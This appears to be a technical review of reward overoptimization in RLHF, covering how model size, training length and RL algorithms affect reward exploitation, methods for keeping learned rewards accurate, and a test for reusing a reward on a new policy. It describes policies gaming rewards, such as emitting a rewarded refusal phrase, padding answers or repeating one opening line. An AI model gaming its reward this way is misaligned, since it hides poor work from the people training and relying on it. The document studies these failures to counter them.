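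Even so, 54.9% of the largest policy's responses were worse than those it gave before RL. Exploitation was also more common among responses whose reward had risen during training, so the largest policy learned at least some of it during RL. Size gave no advantage in exploiting this reward, perhaps because refusing everything takes no skill.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used policies of several sizes but paired each with a reward model of the same size. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold for reward hacking, similar to Pan and colleagues' result, but in a single training environment. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, more capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. The models also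 differed in training and architecture, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the size of both the policy and the reward model. The reward models were *generative*, meaning language models that output which of two responses is better. The task was creative writing, and all the models came from the open Qwen3 family.

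They first trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes as labels. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold judge to label about 21,800 pairs of stories, and trained judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those pairs. At each size they trained an *answer-only* judge, which gives its verdict immediately, and a *reasoning* judge, which generates an argument first. The reasoning judge matched the gold labels more often at every size.

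The researchers then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against these judges with online DPO. At each step, the policy writes new pairs of stories, the frozen judge picks the better story in each pair, and the update makes the policy more likely to write that story. The gold judge compared stories from snapshots of the policies, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

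The table gives the peak rating of the policy trained on an answer-only judge minus that of the policy trained on a reasoning judge.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Gap in peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
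| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Training with the answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, although that judge was less accurate. The average gap of 126 points means the gold judge would rate the better policy's story higher about 67% of the time. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

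A separate comparison, whose ratings are on a different scale, used a policy and judges of 4 billion parameters each. The policy overoptimized against the trained reasoning judge, which was frozen. Its gold rating reached 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while its rating by the reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. At these ratings, the earlier policy's story would win about 85% of the time under the gold judge, while the later policy's would win about 72% of the time under the reasoning judge.

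By step 460, the policy had even fallen behind another policy, at 542, whose reasoning judge had not been trained for the task. It had been ahead ten steps earlier, so the crossover may be noise. Policies peaked at 961 with the trained answer-only judge and 476 with an untrained one.

The reasoning judges may have done worse because of the reasoning itself or because of how they were trained. The answer-only judges learned by supervised training on the correct verdict, while the reasoning judges learned by RL with a reward for reaching it. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the RL may have taught arguments that reach the right verdict on human stories but become unreliable on the policy's stories.

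The gold judge may also favour the answer-only judge's policy, because it is an answer-only model from the same family. The researchers used a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, to compare the best snapshots on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It chose the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (95% interval 42% to 63%), which is inconclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy had the same opening line. A human who read several of these stories would probably object, so the policy may have exploited the gold rating too.

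One reasoning judge also trained a worse policy after 300 steps of its own training than after 250, even though its agreement with the gold labels had risen from 79.2% to 82.3%. Part of the reason could be which pairs of stories the judge got wrong, since an error on one pair can change the policy much more than an error on another. The training code also discarded any pair on which the judge reversed its verdict when the stories swapped places, so different judges supplied different pairs.

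Larger judges mostly helped, even when they were larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the largest answer-only judge, with 14 billion, worked best. Among reasoning judges, the one with 8 billion did slightly better than the one with 14 billion. *RewardDance* (2025) also found that larger reward models improved image generation, and that the larger of two image generators improved more.

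The effect of policy size depended on the type of judge. With a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With a reasoning judge, the largest policy also reached the highest gold rating, but it peaked around step 130 and then declined, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training.

This is the clearest sign in a language model that a larger policy exploits a fixed reward sooner. It doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that policies of different sizes peaked at the same KL divergence, not necessarily at the same step. The largest policy may have moved further per step. Raychev and colleagues' records of KL divergence are too heavily processed to settle this, and each curve comes from a single run.

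### More training steps

The evidence that longer training increases exploitation is stronger, because researchers can track a single policy on a single reward as it trains, but whether true quality falls depends on the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on two verifiers. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly earned credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

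They also scored the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained on the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained on the stronger verifier kept essentially all of its gain.

Pan and colleagues found that more training first raised the true reward and then lowered it in an Atari game where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The longer runs on PBRR's repaired rewards helped in the pandemic simulation but eventually hurt in the glucose simulation.

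Stopping optimization early can also forgo improvement that a good reward would still provide. Raychev and colleagues trained policies with an answer-only judge and varied the DPO coefficient that keeps the policy near its starting model. Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so the policies trained with the higher coefficient could still have improved using the same judge. A limit on divergence set by the amount of data, as in Aouad and colleagues' theory, would allow for that.

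### Better search procedures

A better optimizer can find a reward's mistakes sooner. Yao and colleagues tested this with a deliberately bad reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. They compared three RL algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, at three model sizes. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge classified as exploitation.

| Algorithm | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
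|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53 | 48–53 | 48–53 |
| RLOO | 67–68 | 67–68 | 67–68 |
| DAPO | 67.2 | 48.5 | 45.5 |

(The GRPO and RLOO entries are ranges across all three sizes.)

At 2 billion parameters, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so the algorithm better at maximizing the proxy did more damage. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's resistance to how it rescales rewards. Suppose one of eight responses contains the refusal phrase and earns a reward of 5, while the other seven average −1. RLOO subtracts the average of the other seven, which gives that response an advantage of 6. GRPO subtracts the average of all eight and divides by their standard deviation, which gives 2.6. If the phrase earned 500 instead, RLOO's advantage would rise to 501 and GRPO's would stay at 2.6.

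This protection comes from learning more slowly from extreme rewards, which would be a disadvantage if the extreme rewards were correct. It may also be temporary, because much of the difference between the three algorithms might disappear once they reach the same proxy reward, as it did between RL and best-of-N in Gao and colleagues' experiments. RL also reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-N in those experiments, so a more powerful search can be worth having.

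Giving a policy more possible actions also widens the range of behaviour that training can search. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

### Handing one reward to a different model

Exploitation is only one way in which a reward can suit one policy and fail another. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a reward can also give a new policy too little to learn from. They define the *reward variance* for a prompt $x$ as

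$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt. The variance is high if the reward clearly separates the responses that this policy is likely to give. Accuracy measures only whether the reward puts responses in the right order, however small the differences between their scores.

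The link to learning is easiest to see in a simplified policy with one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each response, where a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, raising $\theta_y$ changes the expected reward at the rate $\pi(y|x)\,(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))$. The squared length of the whole gradient is therefore

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)^2\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

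If the likely responses all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero and the policy barely changes. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient can't grow quickly either. For general language models, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound holds for both the proxy and the gold reward.

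A reward's variance also depends on the policy, so no reward is best for every policy. The proof uses two good responses, A and B. One reward gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, while the other does the same for B. For a policy that gives A 10% of the time and B once in a million, the first reward has a variance of 0.36 and the second 0.000004. A policy with the two probabilities swapped would learn quickly from the second reward and hardly at all from the first.

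Razin and colleagues tested this by training six language models on the same four public reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reward. The table gives the increase in gold reward after a short RL run. Only figures in the same row are on the same scale.

| Starting policy | GRM (Gemma, 2B) | GRM (Llama, 3B) | Tulu (8B) | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
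| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changed with the policy, though some of the differences were within the variation between runs. High reward variance alone didn't make a reward model the best. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and produced the largest proxy gain for every policy, but it was the least accurate on the policies' own outputs and was never the best by gold reward.

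These runs also provide a rough test of the effect of model size. The ratio of gold gain to proxy gain measures how much of the apparent progress was real. Pairing each small model with its larger counterpart gives twelve comparisons across the four rewards. The larger model had a lower ratio in seven and a higher ratio in five, so there is no clear effect of size. However, the runs were short, and the models had no more than about 3 billion parameters.

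In another experiment, Razin and colleagues shrank the gold reward's scores a thousandfold on half the prompts. This altered reward still ranked every pair of responses correctly, but training on it raised the gold reward more slowly than training on less accurate learned rewards. In the first few passes, some learned rewards did better than the unaltered gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on them levelled off sooner and could decline.

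A developer who uses an existing reward to train a new model therefore faces two risks. The new model may produce responses that the reward scores too highly, or its usual responses may all get similar scores. The second risk probably grows as models improve. A reward fitted to a weak model's answers may mainly separate coherent answers from incoherent ones, which is little help in training a model whose answers are all coherent. With the four public reward models, reward variance was 0.50 to 0.64 for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, but only 0.26 to 0.34 for the Instruct version, which had already had more post-training.

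Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance but is unlikely to help, because it also magnifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. It did not change Razin and colleagues' results in preliminary tests. Best-of-N avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a reward that ranks every response correctly is optimal for any policy, even if the scores are close together.

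## Keeping the reward accurate as the policy changes

Developers can try to keep a reward accurate as the policy moves away from the reward's training data, or at least limit the damage from its errors. The table lists the main approaches, of which only the first collects new judgements.

| Approach | What changes during policy training | Data for the change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels | The whole reward model | Comparisons of the current policy's outputs | Labels, which have to arrive while training runs |
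| Reweighted old labels | The whole reward model | The original comparisons, with new weights | Retraining the reward model, and noisier estimates |
| Policy hidden states | A small added module and the scoring layer | Current outputs, labelled by the reward model itself | A reward that needs one policy's internal states |
| Self-labelled outputs | The reward model and a baseline for each prompt | Current outputs, labelled by the reward model itself | Several samples per prompt and frequent reward updates |
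| Ensembles | Nothing | The original comparisons | Training and running several reward models |

### New labels on current outputs

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared one-off labelling with three ways of continuing to label during training. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. A program simulated the human labeller by scoring both responses with a reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and then sampling a choice from the Bradley-Terry model.

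In the offline version, the starting policy wrote all the responses for comparison, and the researchers fitted the reward once. The periodic version stopped after every 25,600 comparisons, restarted both the reward and the policy from their initial parameters, and trained them on all the comparisons so far. The new policy then wrote the next set of responses. The online version never restarted. Each cycle had four steps:

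1. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the labeller compared two of the 16, chosen at random.
2. The reward model took a gradient step on the 64 choices.
3. The updated reward supplied a training signal for the policy on the compared pair, and on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses.
4. The policy also trained on 64 further prompts, with scores from the reward model and no new labels.

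Earlier online algorithms collapsed after a certain number of batches, and the policy's win rate dropped sharply. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave a weaker policy. Asghari and colleagues prevented it by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to the training signal. The signal for response $y$, compared with response $y'$, became

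$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the labeller prefers $y$. If $p$ is 0.7, the signals without the nudge are +0.2 for $y$ and −0.2 for $y'$. An $\epsilon$ of 0.05, an invented value, makes them +0.25 and −0.15. The paper doesn't explain why this works. One possible reason is that pushing down a bad response doesn't determine which other responses gain probability, so it can help to put a little more weight on pushing up responses that the policy actually wrote.

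The collapse shows that fresh labels alone don't keep training stable, since the reward was trained on current outputs throughout. The fix changed the policy's update but not the reward's, which suggests that an inaccurate reward was not the main cause.

The fourth version, information-directed exploration, added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model and asked the labeller about the pair whose outcome the networks disagreed on most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but that figure comes from extending two fitted curves well beyond the data. The measured tenfold saving gives some idea of how far well-chosen comparisons can improve on the slow returns in Aouad and colleagues' law, which doesn't cover comparisons chosen this way.

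The experiment used the same simulator to label the training data and evaluate the results, so it can't detect behaviour that the simulator scores highly but people dislike. The simulator also provides labels immediately. With human labellers, 20,000 choices in batches of 64 would mean stopping more than 300 times to wait for labels.

The periodic version provides the most evidence about reuse, because each round trained a policy from the original starting point on comparisons that came partly from later policies. It did much better than offline training, as repeated rounds also did in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. However, each round also fitted a new reward, so the result supports reusing the *comparisons* but does not show whether the final reward of an online run could train a new policy.

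### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to make better use of existing ones. Their method, OCRM, treats overoptimization as *covariate shift*, meaning that the responses the reward must score change during training while people's preferences between any two given responses stay the same.

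Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that it can't represent people's preferences exactly. The fitted reward then gives up some accuracy on rare responses to be more accurate on common ones, so the best fit changes when different responses become common. Covariate shift would do no lasting harm if the model could represent preferences exactly and had unlimited data.

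Suppose people prefer responses with two paragraphs to those with one, but prefer three paragraphs to four. The reward model can only multiply the number of paragraphs by a constant $b$. In the data from the original policy, 90% of comparisons are between one and two paragraphs and 10% are between three and four. The longer response therefore wins 90% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at $b = \ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. The policy learns to write longer responses, until 90% of its pairs are between three and four paragraphs. In those pairs, the worse response gets the higher reward. More comparisons from the original policy would not fix this, because they would still give $b \approx 2.2$.

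OCRM corrects this by weighting each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w|x)\,\pi_i(y_l|x)}{\pi_1(y_w|x)\,\pi_1(y_l|x)}.$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the original policy, $\pi_i$ is the current one, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. The probability of the label cancels because it depends only on the two responses. In the example, comparisons between one and two paragraphs get a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, and those between three and four get 0.9/0.1 = 9. Refitting with these weights gives $b = -2.2$, which is right for the current policy.

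The full procedure alternates between the two models:

1. Fit the reward to the original comparisons with equal weights.
2. Train the policy on it for 100,000 samples.
3. Compute the weights for the new policy and retrain the reward on the same comparisons.
4. Make the new policy the reference for the KL penalty, since the retrained reward should now be most accurate near it, and continue training.

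Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM on Reddit summaries and short chatbot prompts, using a public 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat the reference responses under the gold reward. The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others is from a single run.

| Policy and task | Standard RL | One correction | Two corrections |
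|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The extra cost was modest. For the smallest model, two corrections lengthened the whole run from 549 to 653 minutes.

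It is much less clear that the weights produced these gains. Such weights vary enormously for text, because each is a product with one factor per token. If the current policy makes each token in a pair of 50-token responses 1.1 times as likely, the pair's weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. If it makes each token 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few comparisons would then determine the fit. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so offsetting a doubling of that weight takes about four times as many comparisons.

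To limit extreme weights, the language model experiments raise every weight to the power 0.001. This turns 13,800 into 1.01 and 0.00003 into 0.99, and a second adjustment brings the large weights even closer to 1. The resulting weights are almost equal, so they correct very little.

The ablations also suggest that most of the gain from one correction comes from moving the KL reference. In one set of single runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, standard RL had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving only the KL reference, with the original reward kept, raised this to 67.5%, and one full correction raised it to 68.6%. Changing the exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 produced no clear trend. Two corrections reached 71.7%, so retraining the reward may also have helped. But the ablations don't include a reward retrained with equal weights, and retraining alone might remove some errors that the policy had learned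 to exploit, because a retrained network can differ from the first one by chance.

Full weights did work in a toy task where each action was a point on a plane and the reward network had four hidden units. Standard training stalled, but the corrected rewards led to a nearly optimal policy in three rounds. This supports the diagnosis, although the ratios are much easier to handle in two dimensions than over a hundred tokens.

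Reweighting also can't help with responses that nobody compared, because there are no comparisons to weight. The formula is still defined for these responses, since a language model gives every text some probability.

A related method adds unlabelled text from the new setting. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trained a reward model on labelled English comparisons while making its internal representations of English and foreign-language text hard to distinguish. Its average accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. That is encouraging for a change of language, but nobody had optimized the foreign text to exploit the reward. In RL, matching the representations of old and new outputs could hide the features that would reveal an exploit.

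### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward

R2M, introduced in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), uses no labels, new or old, during policy training. Its reward model receives both the response and the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers in the policy's last layer as the policy processes that response. An added attention module extracts information from these states and mixes it into the reward model's own representation. That representation makes up the whole mixture at first, and its share later falls to a minimum of 60% or 70%.

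After each policy update, the algorithm updates only the attention module and the final scoring layer. For every prompt, it applies the Bradley-Terry loss, treating the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores within each group.

The labels can't add information about human preferences, because they come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model ranks a padded answer first, the update treats it as the preferred one. Any new information would have to come from the hidden states. Huang and colleagues find that responses with the same preference label have more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, particularly in the deeper layers. So the policy may have learned something in its earlier training that the reward model lacks. But the labels give the reward no signal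 to use that part of the hidden states and ignore the rest.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries with a smaller policy, it raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. Self-labelling without hidden states reached only 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered the summary win rate to 66.9%. The hidden states therefore seem to matter, though language models judged all of these comparisons.

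The reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. AI models had labeled those comparisons too, and the reward had access to the trained policy's hidden states during the test.

R2M's reward is a problem to reuse because it depends on the policy's hidden states as well as the response. A new policy with different internal representations would supply unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues did not test a new policy, but when they replaced the hidden states with random noise of the same mean and variance, the win rate fell to 25.4%, below that of training with the ordinary reward. A developer could keep the old policy and run it as part of the reward, which would mean running an extra model, but whether this would train a new policy well is untested.

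### Rewards trained on their own labels

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) introduces SAVE, which also has the reward model label the policy's outputs but updates the whole reward model. SAVE adds a second output to the model, the *value*, which predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to a prompt. Suppose the value is 3.0 and four responses score 4.0, 3.1, 2.9 and 1.0. SAVE discards the middle two as ambiguous and trains the reward model to score the first further above the value and the last further below it. The threshold for discarding responses relaxes as training proceeds.

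Training of this kind can make a reward more consistent. If the reward model scores clear cases correctly, training on them may improve its scores for similar responses that were less certain. However, the training provides no way to detect errors in the clear cases themselves.

Wang and colleagues present a more optimistic theory, in which the policy searches for responses that expose the reward's weaknesses and the reward learns from them. The proof assumes that the reward's training loss is sensitive to its errors. Confident errors can violate that assumption. In a group with one high-scoring response, a score 0.5 above the value contributes about 0.47 to the loss, and a score 4 above it contributes only 0.02. A badly overrated response therefore adds little to the loss, just as a case the reward has already learned would. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,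 2026) proposes a general hypothesis that policies and their evaluators often converge on shared blind spots when they adapt to each other. Self-labelling seems especially vulnerable to this.

The measured improvements in accuracy are small. SAVE started from a strong public reward model that averaged 76.0% on six benchmarks, and raised the average to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with another. More training on existing comparisons instead raised it to 76.4%. On the benchmark PPE Preference, the score fell from 68.4% to 67.5% with the first policy and rose to 68.6% with the second.

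The design is also sensitive to some changes. Replacing the learned value with each group's actual average score lowered accuracy to about 69%. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, as R2M does for its labels, left accuracy almost unchanged at 76.0% to 76.1%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a fresh policy on the reward from the end of joint training, a test that most work on adaptive rewards leaves out. The table gives win rates as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

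| Policy and benchmark | Trained on the original reward | In-loop policy | Fresh policy on the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 16.3 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 24.4 | 21.6 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 51.7 | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval 2, raw | 59.8 | 62.7 | 62.4 |
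| Arena-Hard 2.0, Qwen3-4B | 30.2 | 33.5 | 33.9 |

The fresh policy beat the in-loop policy in five of the six rows, the opposite of a relearning failure. This is good evidence that a reward can adapt to one policy and still train another. But this is a mild case, because the reward had learned from a large set of comparisons before it was used to train either policy, and its benchmark scores suggest that joint training changed it only a little. The fresh policy was also already a capable model. Some of the differences are small, and the table doesn't show how much they would vary between training runs.

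### Ensembles and pessimism

The remaining approach leaves the reward as it is and limits how much the policy relies on it. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat disagreement between them as a warning that the reward may be wrong. The invented scores below show which errors this can and can't detect.

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest |
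|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Answer that one model overrates | 12, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Padded answer that all five overrate | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Averaging was enough in McKinney and colleagues' grid task, but here it ranks the second answer above the good one. Training on the lowest score corrects that. Neither rule catches the padded answer, because the five models give it similar scores.

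Two papers from 2023 tested pessimism of this kind on language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, used either the ensemble's lowest score or its average minus a penalty for disagreement, and both reduced overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but didn't eliminate it, because the members sometimes shared errors, as is to be expected when they learn from the same comparisons.

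Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, and later work has looked for methods that need less. The methods that Huang and colleagues review include one that uses a reward model's internal representations to check whether a new response resembles the model's training data, and another that averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model. Asghari and colleagues use 100 small networks that share one large backbone. The networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters, but sharing a backbone probably makes them share more errors.

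Asking a labeller about responses that the ensemble members disagree on helps keep the reward accurate, because it shows whether those responses were good. A pessimistic policy avoids such responses, so that information is never collected. However, a pessimistic ensemble can stay frozen and still penalize unfamiliar responses from a new policy, however that policy changes.

### What refitting leaves for the next policy

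There is good evidence that refitting the reward on current outputs helps the in-loop policy. Asghari and colleagues measured the benefit with simulated labels, and PARED's refitted reward stopped the runaway growth in response length that its frozen reward had caused. The effect of refitting on the reward's usefulness for other policies is mostly inferred.

The paragraph-counting example shows how the two aims can conflict. After the correction, the reward has $b = -2.2$, which steers the in-loop policy from four paragraphs to three. A fresh policy that starts from the original model mostly writes one or two paragraphs. The corrected reward would push it towards one, although people prefer two. The uncorrected reward would push it in the right direction at first but mislead it later. A more flexible reward model could represent both preferences, so the conflict should be milder in a large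 network. Ackermann and colleagues did not train a fresh policy on their last corrected reward, so the size of the conflict is unknown.

Old data may protect earlier corrections, and the methods differ in how much of it they keep. The periodic version of Asghari and colleagues' algorithm refits on every comparison so far. OCRM also keeps every comparison, but true importance weights would nearly eliminate the influence of those unlike the current policy's outputs. The online algorithm updates the reward on each new batch of 64 choices, so earlier choices matter only through their past effect on the parameters. SAVE and R2M also learn from the latest outputs alone, though R2M can't alter most of the reward model. Neural networks often get worse at earlier tasks when trained only on new data, so some forgetting seems likely. None of these experiments tested whether the final reward still scored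 the early policy's outputs correctly.

The forgetting may do little harm when the policy changes little, as in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues. They describe combining the reward models from successive rounds as another way to pass on earlier information.

A developer who expects to train another policy has good reason to keep the comparisons as well as the final reward. The developer can use the comparisons to fit a new reward for the new policy's starting point, or to repeat the whole sequence of corrections. OCRM's weights also require the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, which is easy to record when collecting the data but may be impossible to recover once the original model is gone.

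## Testing a learned reward before reusing it

The surest way to find out whether a reward can train a new policy is to train at least one, and preferably several, on it. McKinney and colleagues trained five new policies on each of their HalfCheetah rewards, using the same algorithm and settings as for the in-loop policy, and this was enough to expose a relearning failure. A developer who wants to train a larger model on the reward, or to train for longer, needs a harder test.

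### A retraining test

1. Freeze the reward's parameters and the statistics that normalize its output.
2. Train several fresh policies on it with different random seeds, keeping the in-loop policy's algorithm, settings and training length. To judge a reward-learning method and not just one reward, repeat the reward learning several times as well.
3. Train for longer, then change the RL algorithm, then the size of the model, one change at a time.
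4. Record the proxy return and the gold return throughout each run.
5. Report the spread and the worst policy along with the mean.

Normalization is easy to overlook, but it can change a learned reward even when the reward's parameters stay fixed. Many implementations subtract a reward's running mean and divide by its running standard deviation, which makes training more stable. With a single network, this usually leaves the best policy unchanged, although if episodes can end early, subtracting the mean can turn a reward for surviving into a penalty. In an ensemble, each network has its own scale, so a change in one network's statistics can change which states the ensemble prefers. Suppose two networks score one grid cell at 4 and 0 and another at 1 and 2. With standard deviations of 1, the averages are 2 and 1.5, so the first cell scores higher. If a fresh policy sees a wider range of states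 and the first network's standard deviation rises to 4, the averages become 0.5 and 1.1, and the second cell scores higher. McKinney and colleagues froze these statistics when they retrained policies in their grid worlds.

Policies trained on the same reward share its mistakes, so fifty policies from ten rewards are not fifty independent results. Suppose returns vary with a standard deviation of 20 between rewards and 10 between policies trained on one reward. The standard error of the overall mean is then $\sqrt{20^2/10 + 10^2/50}$, or about 6.5. Treating all fifty policies as independent would give 3.2. A developer who has one reward and plans to reuse only that one should train all the policies on it.

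The changes in the third step go roughly from small to large, so that a failure has as few explanations as possible. The rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired all worked with new seeds, but the insulin-dosing reward showed a weakness only when training ran longer. A new algorithm or model also needs a control run on the gold reward, if there is one, because it may fail regardless of the reward.

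### Two rewards with the same average

The invented results below show why the mean isn't enough. Five fresh policies were trained on each of two rewards. For each reward, the in-loop policy had a gold return of 80 and a proxy return of 100.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A, gold return | 68 | 71 | 70 | 72 | 69 | 70 |
| Reward A, proxy return | 97 | 101 | 99 | 102 | 98 | 99 |
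| Reward B, gold return | 88 | 87 | 86 | 89 | 0 | 70 |
| Reward B, proxy return | 101 | 99 | 98 | 102 | 160 | 112 |

Reward A is safe to reuse at this level of optimization, though policies trained on it get about 10 points less return. Four of the five policies trained on reward B were excellent, but the fifth found a loophole. B has the higher median return, but a developer who kept the policy with the highest proxy return would keep the worthless one. Longer training would also give the other four more time to find the same loophole.

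B would still be useful to someone who could measure the gold return of every new policy, discard the one that failed and keep the one that scored 89. But people who can easily measure gold return seldom need a learned reward.

Five policies are also too few to rule out a loophole. If one seed in five produces a policy that exploits it, a test with five policies misses it 33% of the time, and a test with ten misses it 11% of the time. Even after twenty successes in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 14%. Few developers can afford twenty training runs of a large language model, so they have to look for warning signs within each run. One such sign is a proxy return far above the in-loop policy's, such as the 160 in the table.

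### Without a gold reward

Outside experiments, people have to supply the missing measurement, which they can do by comparing the fresh policy's outputs with the in-loop policy's without knowing which is which. About 100 comparisons give a win rate to within 10 percentage points, so testing five policies takes about 500, compared with the 2,000 that McKinney and colleagues used to learn each HalfCheetah reward. A random sample measures average quality but can easily miss a loophole that appears in 1% of outputs, so it makes sense to also check the outputs with the highest proxy scores.

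An easier option is to use a stand-in for the gold reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) suggest that benchmark builders fit one reward to a large set of human data and judge other learned rewards against it. If no stand-in exists, they suggest grouping similar rewards from different methods or data. They expect larger groups to be more likely to be right, since several methods arrived at a similar answer.

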